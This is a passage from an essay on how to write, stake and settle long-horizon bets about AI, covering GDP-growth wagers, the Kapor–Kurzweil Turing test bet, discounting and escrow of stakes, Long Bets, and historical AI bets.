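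The bettors agreed to calculate GDP per capita by dividing by the number of human beings, whatever the official statistics do. They did this because a government might one day count AI systems as part of the population. If it began counting one AI system for every ten people, a 20% rise in GDP per human would appear in the statistics as a rise of only 9%. This kind of change in a word's meaning is easy to overlook because the word is clear when the terms are written.

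The negotiation records show that Moll posted the previous-peak clause, which protects his side from losing because of a mere recovery, and MacAskill posted the humans-only clause, which protects his side from losing because of a change in how statisticians count people. People who stand to lose money are good at finding loopholes, but mostly the ones that would hurt them. A lone forecaster could get some of the same benefit by showing draft terms to someone who expects the opposite result.

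**Close calls.** BEA publishes three estimates for each quarter, about a month apart, and often revises the figures in later years. Without a rule, the winner could change with each revision. Under the terms, the bet settles as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter. If the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for BEA's third estimate. Revisions after settlement don't reopen the bet. An early estimate of 15.6% would settle it for good, even if BEA cut the figure to 14.9% two months later, which may seem unfair but prevents disputes over later revisions.

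**The arbiter.** If the result is disputed or ambiguous, for instance because BEA has abandoned the series, a neutral third party decides. This is the weakest clause in the agreement. The arbiter is "to be chosen late" (presumably "later"), but the bettors named nobody, set out no way of choosing, and didn't say what happens if they disagree about who is neutral. That may be good enough for a seven-year bet between people who care about their reputations, but in a 150-year forecast everyone who could choose an arbiter would be dead by the time one was needed.

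These clauses make it likely that the bet will be settled without a dispute, but GDP is still not a measure of machine intelligence. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think that an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, because they expect AI to affect the economy with long lags. Moll could therefore win the bet even if machines outperform people at most things.

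The bet is about growth, so the mismatch is a problem only if someone reuses the bet's terms to forecast human-level AI. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement "genuine and important".

Energy consumption might track AI more closely. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders that also uses the previous-peak method. Barnett wins if either gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 1, 2043. Energy is a physical quantity, so it needs no correction for inflation, and its consumption would rise if machines were building factories and data centres faster than economists could value them. But Barnett can win on world product alone, which depends on how one converts currencies. Both measures could also stay flat if the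 machines were highly intelligent and efficient.

### A panel and a test

Nobody publishes an official statistic for intelligence, so a forecaster who wants to measure it more directly needs judges. The best-known attempt is the wager between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, which the non-profit Long Now Foundation has hosted since 2002. Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029. He argued that people learn mostly from experience that they never write down, so a machine that learned from books would give itself away. Kurzweil replied that a machine would need fully human-level intelligence to pass a properly designed test, whatever tricks it used.

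In the test that Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He left much open, including who the judges should be. Rapaport goes as far as to write that there is no such thing as "the" Turing Test, only various tests that resemble it. To settle a bet, somebody has to choose one, and the rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, do most of that work:

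1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third. If one of the men is unavailable, Long Now appoints someone who represents the views in his published essay. If the two members can't agree on a third, Long Now picks someone with a middle position.
2. For each trial the committee appoints three judges and three "human foils", people who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.
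3. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. The computer and the foils may all invent life stories, since a computer that had to be honest about its childhood would fail at once.
4. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must label it human, and its median rank must be equal to or higher than the median rank of at least two foils. Suppose the judges give the computer ranks of 3, 2 and 3, for a median of 3, and the foils have medians of 4, 2 and 1. The computer passes the ranking condition because its median is higher than those of two foils. The ranking condition is needed because easygoing judges could label all four candidates human, and an unconvincing computer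 would then meet the labelling condition.

The fallback appointments are much better than the arbiter clause in the growth bet because they let the wager go ahead without Kurzweil or Kapor, who will be 81 and 79 at the end of 2029. The essays also help a substitute understand what each man meant when he made the bet.

#### The missing number

A formal session must have at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many the computer has to pass. Kurzweil wins if a computer "passes the Turing Test", and the two conditions for passing apply to a single trial. One pass out of three might be enough, or the committee might require two or all three.

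The choice matters a great deal, even for a perfect machine. Suppose a computer is so convincing that the judges can only guess. Each judge ranks the four candidates at random and labels the lowest-ranked one a machine. The computer then passes a single trial only 56% of the time, because chance often puts it below two of the foils. If the trials are independent, its chances in a session of three are:

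| Trials it has to pass | Chance that a perfect imitator succeeds |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92% |
| At least two of three | 59% |
| All three | 18% |

One sentence in the 2002 terms could have set the missing number. The committee can still set it, since it writes the detailed procedures for each session. But if it waits until results are in, both men's representatives will know which number favours their side, and the third member will probably decide. A commenter on the prediction market *AGI When?* also worried that the committee might want more evidence than the votes of two judges out of three.

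#### Who counts as human

The judges, foils and committee members all have to be "Human", which Kurzweil defined as a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, who has not been enhanced by machine intelligence or genetic engineering. This definition keeps the wager about the people Kapor had in mind. If people had computers in their brains by 2029, a machine might easily pass for one of them.

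Tying a definition to a year is a good way to keep its meaning fixed, but this one is already hard to apply. The definition excludes people whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence "used externally", for example through a separate computer. Read strictly, that could exclude anyone who has learned something from a chatbot. A sensible committee would probably ban such help during the interviews. A committee in 2176 may have no such simple solution if everyone by then has modified genes or an implant.

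### The tests of 2025

A widely reported result does not settle the wager in Kurzweil's favour, though it seems to. In March 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported that judges had taken OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer test with GPT-5, a newer model.

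In these tests a judge chatted with one person and one machine at the same time on a split screen, then chose which was the person. Most of the models were told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Without those instructions, the share of tests in which judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person fell to 36%. The tests also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognise an obvious machine.

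| | Kapor–Kurzweil rules | Five-minute tests | Fifteen-minute test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 hours with each candidate | 5 minutes for both chats together | 15 minutes for both chats together |
| Human rivals | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Judges | 3, whom the committee selects | 284 students and online workers | 205 online workers |
| Standard for a pass | Two judges fooled, and a median rank at least equal to two foils' | Judges no better than chance at finding the human | Same |
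| How often judges chose the machine | – | GPT-4.5 73%, Llama 3.1 56%, ELIZA 23% | GPT-5 59%, Llama 3.1 56%, ELIZA 17% |

The most obvious difference is time. The median five-minute game had only eight messages per conversation. Tripling the time to 15 minutes didn't help the judges beat chance, which is some evidence that a longer interview wouldn't help judges identify the machine either. But two hours with one candidate is at least eight times as long as that, and Jones and Bergen write that tests of an hour or more "might be more exacting".

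The judges' behaviour may matter more than the length of the test. In the five-minute tests, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Kurzweil's argument depends on a competent judge who probes everything from current events to personal experience. Jones and Bergen found no sign that judges who knew more about language models did better, but they didn't recruit experts, and they suggest that someone should.

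Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested how much the set-up affects the result. In the simple version, judges had two minutes and a single chat. In the stricter version, they had five minutes with a human and a machine side by side. The researchers also quizzed participants in the stricter version on the instructions, and paid a bonus to both the judge and the human if the judge correctly identified the human. The same off-the-shelf model passed the simple version and failed the stricter one. They also criticise the 2025 study for having the same people play judge and witness in turn and offering no reward for a correct answer.

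Rahimov and colleagues also criticise an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, in which judges talked to one witness at a time and took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time. They argue that even a perfect imitator should not exceed 50%, so a higher figure means something was wrong with the test. The same reasoning would apply to the 73%, since judges who pick the machine as the human that often have evidently noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain the 73% differently: people also vary in how human they seem, so a machine can seem more human than most of them. The Kapor–Kurzweil rules avoid this argument, because a computer that ranks above every foil passes.

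The results weaken Kurzweil's claim that only a fully intelligent machine could pass, at least for short tests. GPT-4.5 did much better when told to use slang, and not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". A judge can apply the wager's terms and get a clear answer about imitation without settling the two men's disagreement about intelligence.

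In April 2026 the wager's page still showed it as open until 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Tests run outside the wager don't count towards it. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* records that Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a long period of dubious claims.

Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the test in time (Barnett 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. The Manifold market resolves yes only if Long Now announces that Kurzweil has won, which requires somebody to organise the test as well as a machine that can pass it. That may explain part of the difference,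 although the two sites also have different users.

### Rewriting a forecast for 2176

The forecast "Machines will be as intelligent as people by 2176" has nearly every fault in Muehlhauser's collection. "Intelligent" is vague, and "people" could mean average people or experts, living in 2026 or in 2176. The forecast also gives no threshold, probability or source of evidence.

The probability is the easiest to add. The base-rate rule with a start in 1956 gives 68%, which will do as an example. "By 2176" should become "by the end of December 31, 2176", since otherwise a machine built that summer would start an argument. The harder job is to define the event, and an official statistic is the cheapest way to do it:

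> **Draft 1.** The official statistics of a country with more than 50 million people will show real GDP per person at least 15% above its highest level in any period a year or more earlier.

A judge could apply these terms in an afternoon without needing an opinion about intelligence. They don't require the Bureau of Economic Analysis, or even the United States, to still exist. The population minimum excludes small countries that strike oil, such as Guyana, whose economy grew by more than 60% in 2022.

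The draft loses most of the original meaning. Cheap fusion power could make it come true without any intelligent machines, and if Moll and Imas are right about the lags, it could remain false for years after such machines exist. It also relies on governments continuing to measure GDP, which they have done for less than a century.

A conversation test comes closer to the subject:

> **Draft 2.** A computer will pass at least two of three trials in one session under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules.

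This draft supplies the missing number and tests a machine on anything people can discuss in writing. But the test is far too easy for a 150-year forecast. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) concerns a similarly demanding test, and in October 2025 its estimate was May 2029. If nearly everyone gives an event a 99% chance by 2176, the result can't be used to tell good forecasters from bad ones. The draft also leaves out physical work, and it requires judges and foils who are human by the standards of 2001.

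A list of tasks can include physical work and can be as hard as the writer likes. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) backed terms of this kind in a bet they offered to Elon Musk, who didn't reply. One task was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. A longer list would give:

> **Draft 3.** One AI system will do at least 90% of a published list of 400 paid tasks as well as the median person who does them for a living.

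A term that compares a system with living workers on a list of 400 tasks, with a 90% threshold, covers a wide range of abilities. The threshold matters, because raising it from 90% to 99% doubled the predicted wait in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Publishing the list is a mistake, since developers could train a system on only those 400 tasks. The comparison with living workers may also be impossible by 2176, because some of the occupations will have disappeared and the remaining workers may depend on AI themselves.

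Those problems go away if the forecaster keeps the list secret and records the human performances now:

> **Draft 4.** There is a 68% chance that by the end of 2176, one AI system will have passed two tests in a row without human help. For each test, a panel draws 40 tasks at random from a sealed list of 400 that people did for pay in 2026. Graders who don't know which results are the machine's compare them with those of 20 experienced workers who did the same task in 2026. The system passes if it equals or beats the median worker on at least 36 of the 40 tasks. The panel holds a pair of tests in 2056, 2086, 2116, 2146 and 2176, and uses each task only once. The Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences each appoint one member of the panel, and those two choose a third. If one body no longer exists, the other appoints both members. If the two members can't agree on a third, they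 draw lots between their candidates. If the panel can't hold the 2176 tests and no system has passed two in a row before then, the forecast is void.

The number of tests matters here for the same reason as in the Kapor–Kurzweil wager. A system that can do only 80% of the tasks on the list has about a 7% chance of getting 36 out of 40 through a lucky draw, and with enough attempts it would eventually pass. Requiring two passes in a row cuts that chance to less than 1% per attempt, while a system that can do 95% of the tasks still passes both tests about 92% of the time. Ten tests of 40 tasks use up the whole list, so there are only five dates.

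The last clause separates a forecast that failed from one that nobody could check. Under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules, Kapor wins if no computer has passed the test by the end of 2029, whatever the reason. Over 150 years, a war or a lost archive could easily prevent the test, and counting that as a "no" would reward doubters for something unrelated to machine intelligence.

Draft 4 costs far more than the others. It requires recording 8,000 performances, with 20 workers on each of 400 tasks, and somebody has to pay for the tests and keep the list secret for 150 years. Some jobs also won't fit this method. A grader can compare two translations or two welded joints, but a recording of someone calming a frightened patient doesn't show how the same patient would have reacted to a machine. The terms leave out consciousness, which Brooks included in his answer to IEEE Spectrum, because nobody has a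 test for it that the panel could use.

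## How to set stakes that keep their value over decades

Suppose two people bet on whether a machine will pass the tests in Draft 4 by the end of 2176. The money would hardly matter to either of them, however good the terms. Economists work out what a future payment is worth today by discounting it. If investments earn 3% a year after inflation, $1 grows to about $84 in 150 years (1.03¹⁵⁰ ≈ 84). Anyone who wants a dollar in 2176 can invest 1/84 of a dollar now, so even a guaranteed claim on that dollar is worth only 1.2 cents today.

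The claim isn't certain, because whoever holds the money may go bankrupt, lose the paperwork or steal it. If the holder has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it lasts 150 years is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%. The two effects multiply:

| Wait | Value today of a certain $1 | Chance that the holder lasts | Value today of $1 with that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 74 cents | 90% | 67 cents |
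| 30 years | 41 cents | 74% | 30 cents |
| 50 years | 23 cents | 61% | 14 cents |
| 150 years | 1.2 cents | 22% | 0.26 cents |

The 1% yearly failure rate is only an assumption, and a holder's chance of lasting 150 years depends heavily on it. That chance is 86% at a yearly rate of 0.1% and about 5% at a rate of 2%.

If both sides only promise to pay later, discounting shrinks the two stakes equally and doesn't change the implied probability. But if they must put up the money early, they lose the return they could have earned by investing it. Suppose Ann gives an event ten years away a 65% chance, Bob gives it 35%, and each would put $100 in a safe for the winner. Each expects to get back $130 on average. But $100 invested at 3% would grow to $134, so both do better by not betting, even though they disagree by 30 percentage points. If the wait is 24 years or more, even someone certain of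 winning should refuse, because the invested $100 would more than double by then.

In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered a bet in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by 2030. Anyone who took the other side had to risk $3 to win $1. One reader objected that this meant locking up money for eight years for a return of at most 33% (less than 4% a year), which is less than an index fund would be expected to earn. The objection fails if the bettors trust each other enough to keep their money invested until the bet is settled, but then each runs the risk that the other won't pay.

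### Inflation, escrow and reputation

The easiest problem to fix is inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, a dollar in 2176 will buy what 5 cents buys now, so a long bet should state its stakes in the dollars of a given year. It also needs a fallback in case the price index it uses no longer exists by the end. Indexing doesn't compensate bettors for the wait, since the 1.2 cents in the table is already today's value of a dollar protected from inflation.

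The bettors can put both stakes in escrow, where a third party invests the money until the bet is settled. If the fund earns the same 3% a year that the bettors could earn themselves, each dollar grows to $84 by 2176 and is still worth a dollar today, ignoring the risk that the holder fails. A 1% yearly risk of failure lowers that value to 22 cents, which is still far more than the 0.26 cents it would be if the stakes were not invested. The drawbacks are the holder's fees and the loss of access to the money.

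In *Long Term Bets*, Jeff Kaufman (2019) describes how he chooses among such arrangements for his own bets. When he trusts the other person and the sum is small, they confirm the bet by email. With more money or less trust, they can both pay into an investment account, though the other person could still cheat or disappear. For people who don't trust each other at all, he recommends an outside institution.

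Some bettors stake only their reputations, which costs nothing and isn't affected by inflation. Wired's *Wanna Bet?* (2002) describes a book in which employees at Bell Labs, a research laboratory in New Jersey, recorded their bets for several decades. A former employee recalled that the stakes were mainly prestige among colleagues. But a reputation is at risk only while people remember what someone predicted. The Bell Labs book disappeared in 1990, and nobody had made a copy. Someone who makes a forecast about 2176 will also be long dead by then, so they won't be embarrassed if it turns out to be wrong.

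### Paying before the end of the world

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan announced a bet that gets around this by paying the pessimist in advance, so he can use the money in the meantime. Caplan immediately paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200 in 2017 dollars if AI that is not aligned with human values hasn't ended the world before January 1, 2030.

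Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, which is a generous condition for him. The terms also include a fallback in case the US consumer price index is abolished or becomes "totally bogus". If either man dies, his heirs take over the bet, but Yudkowsky's heir owes nothing unless the inheritance was more than $200.

Caplan called the worry "fanciful", but the odds don't require him to think so. Let p be the chance that AI ends the world in time, and r the yearly return, after inflation, that Caplan could have earned elsewhere. He breaks even when the discounted value of what he expects to receive equals what he paid:

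(1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³ = 100, so p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

The last column below adds a 1% chance each year that the debt becomes uncollectable for some ordinary reason.

| Return Caplan could earn elsewhere | Break-even chance of doom if the debt is paid | Break-even chance with a 1% yearly default risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 43% |
| 3% | 27% | 16% |
| 5% | 6% | None: he loses on average even if doom is impossible |

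With a return of 5.5%, Caplan could have turned $100 into $200 without betting. He therefore described the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, which he thought highly likely. If he could otherwise have earned 3% and he expected to be paid, his acceptance shows only that he put the chance of doom below 27%, so someone who put it at 20% should have accepted too.

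The terms are even weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. In the comments on the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either. Financially, Sumner is right. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at 3% after inflation, the bank's loan was better than Caplan's whether or not the world ended. Taking Caplan's loan is therefore no evidence that Yudkowsky expected doom, and he probably had some other motive.

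Yudkowsky gave a joking reason for his bet with Caplan. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so he would use Caplan's talent to keep the world going. He added that the bet was not necessarily "a strong epistemic stance". Sumner accepted that the bet could still be worth making as a way for two well-known people to go on record.

Paying up front also exposes the optimist to default. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's credit risk is tied to his views on AI, because the surer people are that the world will end before the repayment date, the less reason they have to save for the repayment.

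A later arrangement tries to reduce this risk. An Effective Altruism Forum user called Bruce gave $5,000 to an organisation chosen by Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI. In return Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion people were alive on each date. They wrote it up as a conditional gift, using a legal template they hoped would be easier to enforce than a wager, though Bruce warned that this wasn't guaranteed. Splitting the repayment meant that Bruce would find out well before 2028 whether Colbourn was paying. The billion-person threshold also avoids an odd feature of Caplan's terms, under which he wins $200 even if only a few thousand people survive and have no use for dollars.

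### When money matters less because everyone is rich

Money can also become less valuable to the bettors because things go very well. Suppose, as in the earlier example of implied probability, that Ann stakes $100 on human-level AI arriving by some date and Bob stakes $300 against it. The implied probability is 25%. But suppose that AI would make both of them so rich that an extra dollar mattered only a tenth as much. Winning $300 would then be worth no more to Ann than $30 is now, so she would need to be 77% sure of winning before the bet was worth making (100/130). Losing $300 would likewise matter less to Bob, since he pays only if he is rich. Both of them could therefore think human-level AI is 77% likely by that date and still agree to odds that imply 25%.

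The effect should be small in the 2026 growth bet, which requires only a 15% rise in average income, but it could be large in a bet on machines that do all human work. An economic boom would probably also raise interest rates. With real rates above 5.5%, Caplan would have earned more by investing his $100 than by winning his bet that the world wouldn't end.

Bruce mentions a partial remedy, which is to state the debt in shares of a stock index. Shares would probably rise with a booming economy, but extra wealth still wouldn't matter to people who already have everything they want. Caplan's method of paying first may work better. Bob could pay Ann now, and Ann could pay him back with a premium if human-level AI hasn't arrived by the deadline. In that case, both would still have a use for the money.

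### A chain of short contracts

Instead of protecting the money during a long wait, bettors can try to shorten the wait. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, proposed a way for two people to bet on a distant event and settle up within a few years. His example used five-year periods, and in their 2022 offer he and Barnett gave people the option of two-year contracts. It works like this:

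1. Two people bet on the distant event at agreed odds.
2. At the end of the period, each privately tells a trusted intermediary what probability they now give the event, and the intermediary announces both at once.
3. They can then close the bet. The payout depends on how far the average of the two new probabilities has moved from the original odds, and in whose favour.
4. Otherwise they carry on for another period, and so on until they settle or the event is decided.

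Suppose Ann and Bob each stake $100 at even odds, so Ann's side pays $200 if the event happens. Two years later, Ann reports a probability of 80% and Bob reports 40%. The average is 60%, so Ann's side is worth $120, which gives her a $20 profit.

Ann has a reason to exaggerate. If she reports 90% instead, the average rises to 65% and she gains another $10. Besiroglu's remedy is to make each person accept further bets at the probability they reported. After reporting 90%, Ann might have to put up $90 against Bob's $10 on something she thinks is 80% likely, which costs her $10 on average and cancels the gain. The follow-up bets must be large enough to remove the profit from lying, which in this example means combined stakes of at least half those of the original bet. Bettors must also be willing to take either side, since Bob could otherwise understate his probability without penalty.

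A commenter called MichaelStJules also pointed out that Ann and Bob may have believed 80% and 40% from the beginning, in which case Ann collects $20 although nothing has happened and neither has changed their mind. They could avoid this by starting at 60%, but only if both were honest about their beliefs before any money was at stake. Another commenter, Dagon, doubted that the two would ever converge, because people who bet against each other often think the other person is reasoning badly and may go on thinking so. Dagon recommended betting on nearer events that they disagree about.

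These problems are tolerable for a bet that ends in 2030, because anyone who keeps claiming a 90% chance and accepting bets at those odds will soon lose money if the event doesn't happen. A bet on 2176 would need 75 two-year contracts, and today's bettors wouldn't live to see the last one. Every payment they received would depend on their own opinions, or on those of whoever took over the contracts.

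### Long Bets

Bettors who want to wait for the real outcome can use Long Bets, the registry that the Long Now Foundation has run since 2002 and that hosts the wager between Kapor and Kurzweil. William Brand (2002) reported in *Charities sure winners from nonprofit's long shots* that its founders, Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly, wanted bets of at least $1,000 lasting 20 years or more. The minimum is now $200 a side and two years, with no maximum for either.

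Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a predictor pays $50 to publish a prediction and an argument for it. A challenger publishes a counterargument, and if the predictor accepts the challenge, both immediately pay in equal stakes. Because betting for private gain would be illegal gambling, the stakes are legally donations to the foundation, and the winnings go to a charity of the winner's choice. The foundation decides who won unless both bettors are alive at the end and agree. It can also choose a replacement charity if the original no longer exists and the winner is dead, but it can't legally guarantee that any charity will be paid.

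The stakes go into an investment portfolio called the Farsight Fund. Half of the growth goes to the foundation and half to the winner's charity. Kaufman calculated that for a minimum bet of $400 in total, the foundation's share would be 41% of the money after 30 years, assuming that investments grow by 6% a year before inflation.

Kaufman assumes that the foundation takes its half once, at the end. The rules don't specify the timing, and over 150 years it would make an enormous difference:

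| $400 growing at 6% a year | After 30 years | After 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | $2,300 | $2.5 million |
| Foundation takes half the growth at the end | $1,350 | $1.25 million |
| Foundation takes half the growth every year | $970 | $34,000 |

Taking half every year cuts the growth rate from 6% to 3%, and the lost growth compounds.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern reviewed Long Bets in 2017 and concluded that donors usually lose by using it. He assumed that the stakes would earn 3% a year in a cautious fund, while a donor's own money would earn 7% in a stock index. A bettor who stakes $1 at even odds can win at most $2 plus the growth, so betting beats investing only if the chance of winning is more than half of (1.07/1.03)ᵗ, where t is the length of the bet in years. That's 54% for a two-year bet and 73% for a ten-year bet. For bets longer than about 18 years, the required chance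 passes 100%, so even a donor who is certain to win would do better to invest the money and give it to the charity later.

Kaufman (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, reaches a less harsh result because he assumes the foundation also earns 7%. A donor who is 75% sure of winning then breaks even on a 16-year bet, and one who is 99% sure breaks even at 75 years. By the same formula, a donor must be more than 99.99% sure to break even on a 150-year bet, and two people on opposite sides can't both be right to be that sure.

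Gwern also objected to the even odds. If one person thinks an event is 60% likely and another thinks it's certain, they disagree strongly but can't bet, because at even odds both would bet that it happens. The foundation replies in its rules that a plain win or loss forces people to write clearer terms. A commenter on Kaufman's post suggested working around the even odds by adding a random element. If both sides want to bet at odds of 20%, they can bet evenly on "the event happens, or a random draw with a 37.5% chance comes up", which has a 50% chance of being true if the event has a 20% chance. This works, but it makes for a strange public prediction.

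#### Buffett's million dollars

The largest bet on the registry shows both the cost and a way to reduce it. The investor Warren Buffett bet that an S&P 500 index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds, after fees, from 2008 through 2017. Ted Seides of the investment firm Protégé Partners took the other side and chose five funds that each invested in many hedge funds. Seides conceded in May 2017. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Warren Buffett wins million dollar long bet*, the index fund returned 7.1% a year and the hedge funds 2.2%.

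Fortune's *The Warren Buffett hedge fund bet tightens* (2011) explained that each side of the million-dollar bet initially paid about $320,000 toward a US government bond that would be worth $1 million at the end. The bond earned 4.56% a year. In the index fund Buffett was recommending, the two stakes would have grown at 7.1% a year to about $1.26 million, so the bond would have cost the winning charity roughly a fifth of the money.

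Buffett noticed that by November 2012 the bond's price had risen so far that it would earn only 0.88% a year from then on. He and Protégé agreed to sell it and buy shares in Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. The charity, Girls Inc. of Omaha, received $2.2 million.

Buffett's stake of $318,250 would have grown to about $630,000 in the index fund. By winning the bet, he got his charity more than three times that. Gwern argues that the charity gained little, calculating that $1 million in the S&P 500 would have grown to $1.85 million by February 2017 without any bet, but the bettors didn't put up the full million in 2008. Buffett avoided the cost that Gwern describes mainly because he and Protégé controlled the investment and kept it out of the Farsight Fund, which an ordinary bettor can't do.

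#### A public record

The programmer who wrote the original software for Long Bets accepts this arithmetic but argued, in a comment on Kaufman's post, that nobody makes a long bet to maximise a donation. Buffett wanted a visible test of his claim about hedge funds, and the bet kept appearing in the news for ten years. Many bettors also like the foundation and don't mind giving it half the growth. And for $1,000, no charitable fund would agree to look after the money for 150 years, display the terms and then judge the result. The registry's longest bet at the time ran from 2002 to 2150.

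The lost book at Bell Labs supports his argument, since a record is only useful if someone keeps it. But Long Bets records less than it could. As of February 2017, Gwern counted only 29 bets in 15 years, and the 19 unfinished ones other than Buffett's had a combined $41,800 at stake. He offered to bet against several predictions on the site, but few or none of the offers led to a bet. The foundation doesn't record such refusals, so visitors can't tell whether nobody wanted to challenge a prediction or its author refused to bet. Among the expired predictions, Gwern found that more than three times as many had turned out false as true, which suggests that people who publish bold predictions tend to be overconfident.

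### Who could hold a stake for 150 years?

In September 2000 Steven Austad and Jay Olshansky, two scientists who study ageing, made a 150-year bet and each put $150 into an investment fund. The Herald reports that the money will go to Austad's descendants if someone has reached the age of 150 with a sound mind by 2150, and to Olshansky's if nobody has. The two men doubled their stakes in 2016.

Early reports put the eventual prize at $500 million. The fund would have to earn about 10% a year to grow from $300 to that in 150 years, although Jean McCann noted in *Wanna Bet?* that the projection also counted on periodic contributions. If prices rise by 3% a year, $500 million in 2150 will buy only what $6 million bought in 2000. At a 3% return after inflation, the original $300 would grow to only about $25,000 in 2000 dollars.

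The choice of investment matters more than the size of the stake. Gwern cites a study of 16 countries between 1870 and 2014, in which shares returned an average of 4.64% a year after inflation and bonds 1.94%. At those rates, a dollar would have grown over 145 years to $718 in shares and $16 in bonds. But a fund with all its money in one country could have lost everything in a war or revolution.

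Benjamin Franklin's experiment lasted even longer. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5% interest to young married tradesmen. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, he expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. The cities were then to spend £100,000 of that on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, after which he expected each fund to hold just over £4 million.

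Both funds survived the full 200 years, but *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts their combined value in 1991 at $6.5 million, against the $36 million Franklin had forecast. Funds that grew as planned but lost an extra 0.9% every year would have fallen short by the same amount. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* attributes the shortfall to incompetence, unpaid loans, poor records and corruption, among other things.

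Both of Franklin's funds lasted 200 years, though a 1% yearly risk of failure would give each only a 13% chance of doing so. But the funds are well known because they lasted, and people rarely write about bequests that vanished. It probably also helped that cities held the money, since cities rarely cease to exist.

Franklin's money lasted better than his instructions for managing it. According to the City of Boston's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, he put the Boston fund in the hands of the town's selectmen and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. Boston abolished its selectmen in 1822, when it became a city. Apprenticeship declined, leaving fewer of the borrowers he had in mind, and Boston eventually stopped making the loans and invested in the stock market instead. This helped the fund grow, but a similar change would ruin a bet, because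 the holder has to preserve the terms as well as the money. Even Franklin's simple instruction to divide the final sum between city and state led to a dispute in Boston that the highest court in Massachusetts had to settle.

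## How bets on AI and robots have been settled

People have settled several bets on AI since the 1970s, all of them shorter than 150 years. Each ended in one of four ways: the deadline passed, the event met the agreed criterion, a judge ruled, or one side conceded early. How a bet ended helps show whether the loser was wrong about AI or only about the terms.

### A deadline that passed

In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet the AI researcher John McCarthy £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Other researchers later joined McCarthy's side. In 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, one of the best programs of the time, and won 3½ to 1½. The rules of chess determined who won, so the bet needed no judge and caused no dispute.

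Levy was right about the decade, but his win was little evidence of what would happen after it. In 1989 a computer called Deep Thought beat him 4–0, so he would have lost a 25-year version of the same bet. When a deadline passes without the event, someone who expected it a year later wins as much money as someone who thought it would never happen.

### A judge's ruling

Most claims about AI are harder to check than the result of a chess match. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a red sphere and a blue cube but often failed to stack them as instructed. It was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts as a description specifies. Scott Alexander wrote that a few months of research would probably fix this. A commenter called Vitor replied that a real solution might be as hard as building human-level AI.

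They bet $100 at even money. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms in full. The terms listed five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder, and an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If they disagreed, Gwern would judge.

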